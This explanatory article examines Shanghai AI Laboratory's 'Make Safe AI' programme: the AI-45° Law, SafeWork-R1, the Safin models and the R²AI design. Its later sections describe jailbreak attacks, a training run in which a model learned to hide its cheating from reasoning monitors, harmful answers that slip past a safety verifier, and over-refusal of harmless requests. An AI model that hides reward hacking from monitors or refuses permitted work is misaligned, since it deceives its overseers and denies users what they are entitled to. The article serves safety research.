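# "Make Safe AI": Shanghai AI Laboratory's programme for building safety into AI models

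## The 2024 proposal: safety and capability should advance together

"Make Safe AI" is the programme of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, for building safety into AI models during design and training. The laboratory contrasts this with "Make AI Safe", its label for the more common practice of developing a model first and adding protections afterwards. The programme is based on the AI-45° Law, a principle that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented in July 2024. Under this principle, AI development should follow the 45-degree diagonal on a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other.

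### The laboratory and its vocabulary

Zhou is the laboratory's director and chief scientist. *通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径* (Zheng, 2024) also lists him as holding a chair at Tsinghua University and as the founder of a company, Xianyuan Technology. He still led the laboratory in September 2026, when he gave the speech *“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (Zhou, 2026) on AI for scientific discovery, another of the laboratory's main lines of work. The laboratory develops its own models and runs a testing platform on which nearly a hundred large models had undergone safety evaluation, according to *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2025). MERICS, in its *Profile* of the laboratory, considered which institution might coordinate China's AI safety work and called the laboratory "undoubtedly an important player".

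*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the laboratory's own researchers, gives the clearest definitions of the two slogans. It lists three kinds of method under "Make AI Safe": alignment fine-tuning (further training that steers a finished model towards approved behaviour), red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and guardrails (filters around its inputs and outputs). It says these methods work against known risks but are reactive, brittle and expensive. "Make Safe AI" means designing systems "to be safe by construction". The paper's examples, all from other researchers, are formal mathematical guarantees and Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. The paper later redefines "Make Safe AI" to mean that a system keeps learning to be safe.

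That paper, dated 4 September 2025, is the earliest dated text found to contain both slogans. Neither slogan appears in the fullest newspaper account of Zhou's July 2024 speech, *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), or in the position paper that followed in December 2024. Xinhua Silk Road used a similar phrase, "Building Inherently Safe AI", on 1 August 2025. The laboratory's safety research group, AI45Lab, describes its mission as moving the industry from one slogan to the other, but its statement is undated. Zhou may have used both slogans in speech before September 2025. He was already making the complaint behind them in July 2024, when he objected that safety work comes after the fact.

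Alongside its slogans, the laboratory uses the Chinese term 内生安全, literally "safety generated from within". English texts from or about the laboratory translate it as intrinsic safety, endogenous safety or endogenous security, since 安全 means both safety and security. The term was already used in Chinese network security, where the engineer Wu Jiangxing applied it to systems whose architecture resists attacks, even those that exploit undiscovered flaws. In his "mimic defence", several components do the same job in different ways, and the system compares their outputs and replaces any component whose output disagrees with the others. Engineers can specify such a structure in advance, but a large language model acquires most of its behaviour from training, which makes this kind of safety harder to achieve.

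### The speech and the law

Zhou spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. The six previous conferences had concentrated on development, and this was the first to make AI governance an explicit theme, according to Wenhui Daily (2024). Zhou attributed the public's worries about AI, including data leaks, forgery, job losses and loss of control, to unbalanced development. His chart showed capability growing exponentially along the horizontal axis. The vertical axis showed the usual safety techniques, which he described as scattered, fragmented and late. He said AI was therefore limping, which the laboratory's English papers call "crippled AI".

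He attributed safety's lag behind capability to lower investment. Safety research, he argued, was less systematic and had less talent, weaker commercial drive and less computing power behind it. Gao and colleagues give no figures for these gaps. Fixing a shortage of people and computing power means allocating resources differently, which is a matter for funders and company boards as much as for engineers.

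*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), with Zhou as corresponding author, set out the principle in writing that December. It proposes that capability and safety "should ideally progress in parallel", improving at the same rate. The paper allows flexibility "within a defined range" but never defines the range. In the speech, Zhou had put the tolerance in terms of time, saying that development may fluctuate in the short run but must not stay below or above the line for long.

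The second prohibition is the unusual one. Zhou argued that too much safety for too long would hold back development and industrial use, and Sun and colleagues later repeated that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". This makes sense if making a system safer limits its capability or slows its development. Yang and colleagues observe that guardrails often make a system less flexible and less usable. Safety research also takes researchers away from other work. But the laboratory hopes that building safety in will reduce these trade-offs. If training could raise both safety and capability at once, as the laboratory later attempted with the model in *SafeWork-R1* (2025), there would be no reason to object to a system well above the diagonal. The upper limit on safety suits the add-on protections that the programme wants to move away from. It is also hard to reconcile with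 Zhou's remark in the same speech that the field needs a technical system that puts safety first.

Below the diagonal, Yang and colleagues mark two boundaries. Red lines stand for catastrophic and irreversible outcomes. Yang and colleagues take their list of these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. On the chart these occupy the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. The yellow line is an early warning before that region. Models that cross it need more rigorous assurance than the basic testing that is enough below it. The paper presents this arrangement as a complement to the responsible scaling policies of the American developer Anthropic. The laboratory later applied the colours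 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which sorted risks in seven domains into red, yellow and green zones.

The yellow line has two definitions. In the December 2024 paper, it signals that a system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. This threshold depends on capability alone, so it is a vertical line on the chart. Sun and colleagues define it as a warning "when capability begins to outpace safety", which is a threshold on the gap between the two and runs beside the diagonal. A very capable model whose safety score matches its capability score has crossed the first line but not the second, so a regulator's decision about whether it needs extra scrutiny could change with the definition used.

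### Measuring the angle

An angle on a chart depends on the scales of its axes, and neither capability nor safety has a natural unit. Suppose a developer scores both from 0 to 1, and its next model moves from 0.6 on each to 0.8 for capability and 0.7 for safety. The slope is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5, which gives an angle of about 27 degrees, well below the law's 45 degrees. If the developer instead scores safety from 0 to 2, the same change in safety is from 1.2 to 1.4, so the slope becomes 1 and the angle is 45 degrees.

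Scores with a ceiling distort the comparison more than doubling does, because they compress progress near the top. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine tenths of the remaining failures and a rise from 0.60 to 0.69 removes less than a quarter, yet the two look equal on the chart. The proposal is also ambiguous about whether safety should match capability in its rate of improvement or in its level. Yang and colleagues ask for equal rates of improvement, whereas Sun and colleagues warn against persistent dips below the line. A developer that starts at 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for safety, and then improves both equally, meets the demand for equal rates but stays below the line throughout.

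Sun and colleagues reproduce scores from a ranking site, aiben.ch, and conclude that leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 score significantly higher on capability than on safety. *Position*, a set of slides by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, credits the same site for a chart whose axes both run from 0.5 to 0.9. Neither credit identifies the tests behind each score or how the site weights them. Without that information, the gap is hard to interpret, because its size depends on how difficult the safety tests are.

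Published safety tests show how much room there is for improvement. Stanford's HELM project runs two test suites, and two Future of Life Institute summary sheets, *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), give average scores for the same six models on each suite. Both sheets were retrieved on 3 November 2025.

| Model | HELM Safety | HELM AIR |
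|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

With an assumed capability score of 0.85, Grok-4 falls almost exactly on the 45-degree line under the first suite and deep in the lower right under the second. The two suites roughly agree on the order of the models, so the scores carry information, but they can't be used to measure how far a model is from the line.

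Scores can also vary widely between tasks in a single suite. On the safety tasks in *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which ranks models on safety and capability together, average scores range from 0.31 to 0.99, and about a third of the tasks have averages above 0.9. An unchanged model's score can also fall when the prompts are updated. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.59 on a 2024 set of prompts and 0.45 on the updated English prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), with the same judge and scoring rule.

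A developer could avoid much of this problem by fixing its tests and scales in advance and using them on each generation of its own models. It could then tell whether safety was keeping up with capability on those measures. The 45-degree angle would still depend on the tests and scales chosen, so two developers that chose different ones could not compare their angles.

### Whether equal pace is enough

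Even with agreed scales for safety and capability, equal progress on both might not be enough. The expected harm from a system is roughly the number of times people use it, multiplied by the chance of failure per use and the damage per failure. If greater capability leads to ten times the use, or ten times the damage per failure, the failure rate has to fall to a tenth to keep expected harm the same. For the gravest dangers, each gain in capability should therefore require a larger gain in safety than the last.

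Some evidence suggests that risk rises with capability. Lü (2026), in *从“说错话”到“做错事”，AI安全焦点正在转移*, reports a talk by Shao Jing, a research scientist at the laboratory, on simulated financial fraud with several AI agents, in which the rate of successful deception rose closely with the model's capability. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports a warning from the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. But Shao also described an experiment on a computer cluster in which weaker open models took more resources than Claude did because they were not clever enough to avoid it. Risk therefore does not always rise with capability, since more capable models cause less of the harm that comes from incompetence.

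Yang and colleagues partly concede the point. They expect red-line dangers to increase as systems approach or pass human-level intelligence, and they ask for stricter assurance beyond the yellow line. In effect, they demand more safety per unit of capability as capability grows. The diagonal would still hold if the safety score measured whether a system's protection was adequate for its capability, since equal scores would then mean enough safety at any level of danger. But whoever assigned the scores would have to work out how much safety a given capability requires, because the law would no longer specify it.

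The law can be defended as a rough guide rather than an equation. Yang and colleagues call it a "guiding principle" in what they label a position paper, and Zhou said that development should keep "broadly" to the line. Read this way, the law means that developers shouldn't let safety fall further and further behind, and it gives them a picture to use when arguing over budgets. The critique of units doesn't undermine this advice, but it does remove the precision that the words "law" and "45°" suggest. Because the guide permits deviation without stating how much or for how long, outsiders can't show that a developer has departed from it.

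In July 2026 Zhou told reporters that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he preferred to compare them to mountaineering, where each step up needs firm ground underfoot. Fan and Jiang (2026), in *中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, present this as a new formulation. It keeps both of his earlier warnings, against ignoring risk to reach the summit and against standing still for the sake of safety. Taken literally, though, it is stricter than the 2024 law because it requires every step to be safe, while the law requires development to follow a line only in the long run and so allows a lapse in safety to be made up for later.

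### The causal ladder

The law sets a direction but doesn't specify techniques. For those, Zhou and his colleagues drew on the "ladder of causation", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to sort questions about cause and effect into three rungs. The first rung, association, covers which things occur together, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of recovery among people seen to take the drug. The second, intervention, covers the effects of an action, such as whether recoveries would rise if doctors gave the drug to everyone. This is P(y | do(x)), the probability of recovery when someone imposes the drug, which can differ from P(y | x) if healthier people were choosing the drug anyway. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened otherwise in a single case whose outcome is already known, such as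 whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

Yang and colleagues match each layer of their Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) to a level of causal reasoning. The Approximate Alignment Layer corresponds to association. Its typical method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns patterns from good questions and answers. The Intervenable Layer corresponds to intervention. One of its methods is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers change a model's internal features or weights to see how its behaviour changes. The Reflectable Layer, at the top, corresponds to counterfactuals. For this layer the paper proposes world models, which a system could use to predict the downstream effects of its decisions and explore "what if" scenarios before acting. In July 2024 Zhou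 judged that most existing work was on the first layer, with some attempts at the second.

The laboratory's layers are adapted from Pearl's rungs, but they classify methods rather than questions. A mathematical result separates Pearl's rungs. Two causal models can agree on every observed correlation and still disagree about what an intervention would do, so data from a lower rung do not in general settle a question on a higher one. Yang and colleagues offer no comparable result to show that techniques on one layer cannot achieve what techniques on the next can. They also describe the second layer as the one where AI models work out what would happen under an intervention, but in most of the methods they list there, people intervene on the model.

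The changing position of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suggests that the ladder only loosely determines how to classify safety methods. RLHF, the best-known way of aligning a model with human preferences, trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. Zhou's speech placed preference alignment on the first layer. Five months later the paper put RLHF on the second, because humans intervene in the training loop. In September 2025 Sun and colleagues moved it back to the first level of an extended ladder, next to activation steering, which directly alters a model's internal signals and so would ordinarily seem to be an intervention. If causal theory determined the classification, RLHF would have stayed on the same level. The ladder is mostly an analogy as a way of classifying safety methods, although interpretability experiments do use interventions in Pearl's sense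 and the laboratory has also studied causal reasoning in its own right.

The paper defines five levels of trustworthiness across its three layers. A system reaches the first, perception, when it takes in and interprets information reliably. The second, reasoning, requires steps that people can follow and verify, and the third, decision-making, extends this requirement to systems that act in the physical world, such as robots. Autonomy means that a system regulates itself while working alone, and collaboration means that it deals safely with people and other AI systems. Yang and colleagues placed Llama, Qwen and the laboratory's own InternLM at the first level. They placed OpenAI's o1-preview at the second because it reviewed policy and checked safety as it reasoned. The higher levels depend more on the Reflectable Layer. They also require more capability, since a system must be able to work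 alone before it can be trusted to do so. This scale therefore cannot serve as the safety axis of the 45-degree chart, which needs a measure that can stay the same while capability rises.

The paper is also less one-sided than the later slogans, because it makes outside checks part of the plan from the beginning. Yang and colleagues ask for "endogenous trustworthiness", which comes from safety mechanisms inherent in a system's design and operation, and "exogenous trustworthiness", which comes from mechanisms that give assurance from outside. They also call for governance over a system's whole life, with governments, companies and civil society taking part. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, quote Zeng Yi of Renmin University making a similar argument, that a model's inner architecture and external norms have to work together.

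The chart, however, has one safety axis for both kinds of protection. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned perfect safety scores of 1.00 entirely through moderation in the developers' interfaces, which blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. Both would be at the top of the safety axis because of an add-on filter, the kind of protection the laboratory calls "Make AI Safe".

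## SafeWork-R1: a model trained for safety and capability at once

In July 2025 the laboratory tried to show that training could improve a model on both axes of its chart, safety and capability. The model it trained to show this, SafeWork-R1, takes text and images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The laboratory made it from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a finished assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a four-stage method called SafeLadder. All four stages are post-training, meaning further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data.

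### How SafeLadder works

SafeLadder begins with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which teaches the model to reason at length. The developers took long, step-by-step answers from open datasets, added more from stronger "teacher" models, and trained the model to reproduce them. When a problem came with an image, they turned the image into structured text so that a text-only teacher could solve the problem. They threw out solutions whose answers failed a check.

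The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier (a model or rule) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The developers did this first for general capability alone, then for safety, values and general capability together. They chose this order because they had seen that safety "tends to degrade or be forgotten" when training on harder tasks comes after it. They also expected a more capable model to be better at spotting danger in a complicated prompt. To prepare the model for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, they reworded unsafe questions by swapping in synonyms and rearranging sentences.

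The reward for each answer is a weighted sum of four scores:

reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task performance

The visual focus score rewards attention to the parts of an image that matter. The helpfulness score rewards useful answers to harmless requests and careful answers to risky ones. The format score requires the model to set out its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. The task performance score covers harm, values, factual accuracy and instruction-following. The developers weighted the four scores similarly so that none would dominate.

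A simple rule can check a sum but not whether advice is dangerous, so the developers trained three verifiers. The safety verifier is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model related to the base model. People labelled its training examples in six categories, including "unnecessary refusal", so that it could penalise excessive caution as well as harm. On the laboratory's own test set it was right 85.7% of the time, against 77.9% for GPT-4.1, the next best. It was still wrong about one time in seven, and training can reinforce any kind of bad answer that the verifier tends to approve.

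The value verifier was trained on about 80,000 examples of value conflicts. It labels an answer "good" or "bad", and the probability it gives to "good" can serve as a score. The knowledge verifier favours answers that are both correct and confident. In its training data, correct but uncertain answers counted as failures, because checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses.

The third stage shortens the model's reasoning. The developers had noticed that reasoning models often write unsafe things before giving a safe answer. For each general question, they sort the model's answers by length and slightly adjust the training signal in favour of the shorter half. If every answer is correct and receives a reward of 1, the shorter ones gain 0.025 and the longer ones lose 0.025. If all the longer answers fail, the adjustment is zero. Safety and value questions get no adjustment.

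In the last stage, the model learns to search the web and state how sure it is. At each step it thinks, searches or reads a page, and then updates its confidence. Training aims to maximise accuracy while keeping reliability, the match between confidence and correctness, above a set minimum. When reliability falls below that minimum, the algorithm gives reliability more weight in the reward. On four sets of research questions, the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 43% to 8%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 43%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but was confidently wrong 46% of the time.

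### The results

The laboratory compared SafeWork-R1 with its base model on four safety benchmarks. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful requests with images, and MSSBench contains requests whose safety depends on the situation in the image. XSTest-Safe contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the laboratory counted any safe answer that was not a full refusal as a success. In SIUO, the text and the image are each harmless alone but together call for a careful answer.

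| Test (higher is better) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| XSTest-Safe | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| Average of the four safety benchmarks | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| FLAMES (Chinese-language values test) | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| Average of five reasoning benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 |
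| Harmless responses, single-turn attacks | 79.4 | 95.4 |
| Harmless responses, multi-turn attacks | 60.6 | 90.2 |

The headline result of *SafeWork-R1* is an average safety improvement of 46.54% over the base model. This appears to be a relative gain. It can't be in percentage points, because the four-benchmark average rose by 25.8 points, from a starting score of 63.4. The published scores don't reproduce the 46.54% exactly. Dividing 25.8 by 63.4 gives 40.7%, while averaging the relative gains on the four benchmarks gives about 54%, or about 48% with the two value benchmarks included. Averaging relative gains gives most weight to tests on which the base model did badly, such as SIUO, where the relative gain was 137%. SIUO also accounts for half of the rise in points.

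The 13.45% average gain on seven general benchmarks is almost certainly a relative increase too. The average on the five reasoning benchmarks rose by 7.7 points, and half of that came from one set of olympiad problems, where the score went from 40.4 to 59.9. On IFEval, the failure rate almost doubled, from 13.7% to 25.1%. The laboratory describes this as no significant drop, but it doesn't fit the claim that safety came "without compromising general capabilities".

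The laboratory also says the model satisfies the AI-45° Law. On the averages in the table, safety rose 3.4 times as much as capability, an angle of about 73 degrees. The model began close to the 45-degree line and ended well above it, so the laboratory was treating a rise in both as enough to satisfy the law.

For the attack tests, the developers used about 30 fixed jailbreak methods, automated attacks and longer conversations. SafeWork-R1 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on single-turn attacks and better on multi-turn ones, where Claude scored 81.0%. But the answers were judged by the laboratory's safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. If the model had learned to write harmful answers that the verifier misses, those answers would go undetected in this test. When the developers read some of the conversations themselves, they found signs of this problem in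 answers that contained harmful content but had not received high harm scores from the verifier.

In the human evaluation, 243 people talked with five models in random order, for at least five turns each, and the laboratory kept 237 valid responses. It reports that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to the leading models and better in some respects on safety, values and knowledge. It also reports that the model never used deceptive strategies, based on software that analyses the language of conversations. This is weak evidence because a false statement can be worded just like a true one.

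SafeWork-R1's safety average was higher than those of GPT-4.1 (84.1) and Claude Opus 4 (75.3). Newer models have since replaced both, so only the comparison with the base model still matters. No outside group appears to have published a test of SafeWork-R1.

### The "safety aha moment"

The laboratory says SafeWork-R1 developed an intrinsic "safety mindset", including moments of spontaneous insight. In one example, a user asks how to improve balance while snowboarding and attaches a picture of a trick in a city. The model gives the advice, then adds a warning about snowboarding in urban areas.

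To look for such moments inside the model, the researchers measured the mutual information between its internal state at each token (a word or piece of a word) and a safe reference answer written by GPT-4o. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It jumped at certain tokens, often words such as "remember", "avoid" and "legal". After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to reason more briefly, its peaks fell more often on these words and less often on words such as "however" and "but".

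These peaks show that the model's state at those points carries information about the safe answer, but not that the model uses this information to decide what to write. The peaks might partly reflect style, since safe answers from GPT-4o probably also contain a lot of "remember" and "avoid". On Pearl's ladder, this is evidence of association. To reach the second rung, the researchers would have to alter the model's state at a peak and see whether its answer became less safe, and they report no such experiment.

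### What caused the gains

The claim that safety and capability "coevolve" could mean that training for one improves the other, or only that a developer can train for both and see both improve. The SafeWork-R1 results support the second, weaker reading. Its developers used stronger models to teach it to reason, then trained it on general tasks and safety tasks, and its scores rose in all three areas. But they report no control model that went through the same stages without the safety and value rewards, so the results don't show how safety training affected capability. Their one relevant comparison found that a model trained to reason more briefly was safer than one without that training, but this isolates the effect of reasoning length, not of safety training.

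Some of SafeWork-R1's capability gain probably came from learning to reason, judging by a version the laboratory built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. That model could already reason at length, so the laboratory skipped the first stage of training. The success rate of HarmBench attacks on it fell from 21.8% to 0.5%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, slipped from 59.1 to 58.1, whereas SafeWork-R1 had gained 9.1 points over its own base model. The DeepSeek version did improve on other tests, including competition mathematics (67.1 to 74.2), so at least the safety training didn't cancel out the benefits of the general training.

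### Whether the reward sees the reasoning

It is unclear whether SafeWork-R1's verifiers scored its written reasoning or only its answers. The developers say that the safety verifier can work with or without the reasoning and that it scores final outputs. But they present the third stage as a remedy for unsafe reasoning, and their training software supports verifiers that take the reasoning as input.

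This matters because penalties on written reasoning can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

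If SafeWork-R1's verifiers scored its reasoning as well as its answers, some of the safety language in that reasoning may be there because it earned reward, and may be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answers. This is much less of a concern if they scored only the answers.

### Which slogan the model fits

SafeWork-R1 looks a lot like "Make AI Safe" as Sun and colleagues define it. The laboratory fine-tuned another company's finished model, using jailbreak prompts to harden it, and also built something close to a guardrail. While the model generates text, separate "value models" score four possible continuations for safety, values and knowledge. Another module weights each score based on the user's prompt, and the system keeps the continuation with the highest total.

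On 1,000 of the laboratory's own safety prompts, this guidance raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. The gains for values (96.2 to 97.5) and knowledge (74.7 to 75.6) were much smaller. According to the developers, safety improved more because safe replies to dangerous requests tend to look alike, which gives the safety model a clear target.

Sun and colleagues have a possible answer to this objection. They say that the central model of a safe system should start from "a leading foundation model", but that its safety is still part of its reasoning rather than a layer on top. On this view, developers can add safety late as long as it becomes part of the model. But ordinary preference training also changes the model itself, so many of the methods that the laboratory calls "Make AI Safe" would meet this standard too. SafeWork-R1 does differ from the simplest of them because it reasons about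 risk before it answers. A better test of whether safety has become part of a model is whether it survives later training. The laboratory didn't test SafeWork-R1 this way, and its own remark about forgetting gives reason to doubt that the model's safety would survive.

### Building safety in earlier

Developers can also act before post-training, by choosing what a model learns. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI on Deep Ignorance, a project that removed material on biological weapons from a model's pretraining data. The resulting models did far worse on a biosecurity test, and restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning took more than ten times as much effort as undoing any other method. The approach wouldn't teach a model to notice the danger in a snowboarding photograph, and it works only for knowledge that is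 self-contained, hard to reconstruct and safe to leave out. Biderman thinks little qualifies beyond chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A Google DeepMind team also found that most of the safety-relevant properties it examined in Gemini came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warned against assuming the same of other model families, and SafeLadder's large gains show that later training can still greatly change safety scores.

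The laboratory next changed the model's architecture. *Safin-1* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) calls its approach "Making Safe AI" and counts supervised fine-tuning among the after-the-fact methods. The models are again built on Alibaba's, this time two from the Qwen3.5 series. The developers gave them a memory of their own earlier internal states and a router that selects which states to use at each token. They then added a learned "Safety State" to the memory and trained it on 1,915 conversations while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

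This time there was a control. The developers trained LoRA, a common small add-on for fine-tuning, on the same conversations for the same number of steps. The figures for the larger model are:

| Larger Safin-1 model (%) | Before | With Safety State | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, average | 5.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.6 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
| Capability, average of four tests | 82.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

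The Safety State was barely better than LoRA at stopping attacks, but it caused far fewer needless refusals. Both made the model less capable. SafeWork-R1's results could have hidden a similar trade-off, although SafeLadder trains on general tasks alongside safety partly to avoid one. The Safety State is an odd example of intrinsic safety, because an operator can remove it and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

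*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from October, adds a way to remove dangerous knowledge. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. The developers added 16 experts to each layer, trained the model so that knowledge about biological and cyber weapons collected in them, and deleted them from the public version. They then used a multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores 25%, to compare this with a standard unlearning method that edits the shared parts of the model.

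| Accuracy on hazardous biology questions (%) | After removal | After further ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard unlearning | 56.9 | 81.7 |
| Removable experts, put back during training and then deleted again | 36.2 | 40.8 |
| Removable experts, left out during training | 36.2 | 64.0 |

The original model scored 82.6%, so ordinary training almost completely undid standard unlearning. Removable experts did much better, but only when the developers put them back for the further training. Someone who downloaded the public version would not have these experts, so the last row would apply to them. In that row, much of the knowledge returned though nobody was trying to restore it.

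Safin-1.5 also went through safety training based on successful attacks. A multi-turn attack worked on Safin-1.5 32.1% of the time, down from 64.8% for Safin-1 and lower than for any of the four leading models in the comparison. But Safin-1.5 fully answered only 86.8% of harmless requests, while each of those four models fully answered at least 98.8%.

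## Safety as something a system keeps learning

Safin-1.5 learned from successful attacks, but only until its training ended. A year earlier, Sun and colleagues had argued in *R²AI* that a safe system should never stop learning from attacks. They call this idea "safe-by-coevolution" and model it on the immune system, which learns from each infection. R²AI, short for "resistant and resilient AI", is their design for such a system. Resistance means withstanding known threats, and resilience means recovering from unforeseen ones and adapting to them. In 2026 Sun and colleagues presented the work at ICML as a position paper, with a new title and the same abstract.

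In both versions, Sun and colleagues criticise earlier "Make Safe AI" designs as well as "Make AI Safe". They object to the earlier designs on the grounds that nobody can anticipate every danger a system will meet in an open-ended world.

### Three designs and their likely replies

Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024, has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification within that model. The laboratory objects that the proof covers only what the model and the specification include. A supporter could reply that the world model can represent uncertainty, and that a system can fall back on a simple, safe mode when events stop matching the model. R²AI also relies on this approach, citing Guaranteed Safe AI when it assumes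 that developers can build a verifiably safe system to start from.

Bengio's Scientist AI would generate theories about the world and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could also check other systems' proposed actions by estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking any for which the chance was too high. Bengio would probably answer the charge of rigidity by saying that Scientist AI can go on learning from new data without having any goals. If so, the laboratory's case for continual learning doesn't count against Scientist AI.

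Tool AI, an idea associated with the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, gives people information or plans and leaves the action to them, as a route planner does for a driver. This is a commercial weakness because customers often want software that does the whole job. People may also approve plans without reading them. Supporters can answer that these are reasons to restrict what the software may do on its own.

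The main disagreement is over whether a system should form its own goals. Sun and colleagues accept the hypothesis that risk is greatest when a system combines intelligence, the means to act and self-generated goals, and that any two of these may be manageable. Scientist AI and Tool AI follow directly from this hypothesis, because they leave out self-generated goals. Sun and colleagues keep all three and put goal formation under continual supervision. They expect safety-aligned goals to keep behaviour consistent in situations that training did not cover.

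They also admit that such goals may drift or become a poor substitute for what people wanted. For example, a system whose goal was to lower the rate of successful attacks on it could succeed by refusing almost everything, or by producing harmful answers that the verifier misses. They propose testing the goals by red teaming and causal reasoning, so the dispute depends on whether supervisors can spot a bad goal in a system that may be more capable than they are. The laboratory's best argument is that companies are already building agents, and somebody has to work out how to supervise them. That makes supervision of goals worth studying, but it doesn't show that a developer with a choice should add goals.

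### One request through R²AI

Suppose a user asks for a telephone script that would persuade bank staff to reset another customer's password, and says it is training material for the bank's call centre. The request first goes to the Fast Safe Model, a lightweight filter made of rules for known attacks and detectors for particular threats. The filter would stop a familiar jailbreak by itself, but this request is ambiguous, so the filter passes it to the Slow Safe Model with notes about the possible risk.

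The Slow Safe Model, a large reasoning model, writes the system's answers. It might work out that call-centre staff need to recognise such calls, not make them, and so describe the warning signs instead of writing the script. Its answer goes back through the fast filter before the user sees it.

If the slow model is fooled and the script gets out, the system relies on a user's report or an automatic monitor to record the failure. The case then goes to the "safety wind tunnel", a simulated environment. There, a trained model called the Attacker produces variations on the trick, from small changes of wording to long conversations, and tests them on the filter, the slow model or both. A Verifier judges whether each response is a violation. The fast filter is patched immediately, while the slow model learns the general pattern more gradually through reinforcement learning. The designers expect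 the filter to absorb more of what the slow model has learned over time, which would reduce the computation needed for safety.

Sun and colleagues describe the two safe models as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will then choose its best response. The slow model leads and plans for a changing environment. The fast model follows and treats both the slow model and the environment as fixed. They describe the game only in words, without writing down the payoffs or giving an algorithm for solving it.

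"Reset-and-recover" is meant for the worst failures. The system halts, uses trusted older versions of its components to diagnose what went wrong, redefines what counts as safe and rebuilds a version that meets the new definition. The idea extends James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Sun and colleagues add the system's own past versions as extra layers. Those layers may not be very independent, because an unforeseen attack that works on the current version would probably have worked on earlier ones too.

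### Five levels

Sun and colleagues also extend the laboratory's causal ladder into five levels of "Make Safe AI". The lower two levels provide resistance and the upper three provide resilience.

| Level | Source of safety | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment | Training steers the model towards approved behaviour | Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF |
| 2. Intervention | Monitors detect unsafe behaviour and interrupt it | Output monitoring, interpretability |
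| 3. Mimetic reflection | The model imitates safe reasoning and anticipates risks | Simulating outcomes before acting |
| 4. Evolutionary reflection | Protections adapt as the system and its surroundings change | Continual training against new attacks |
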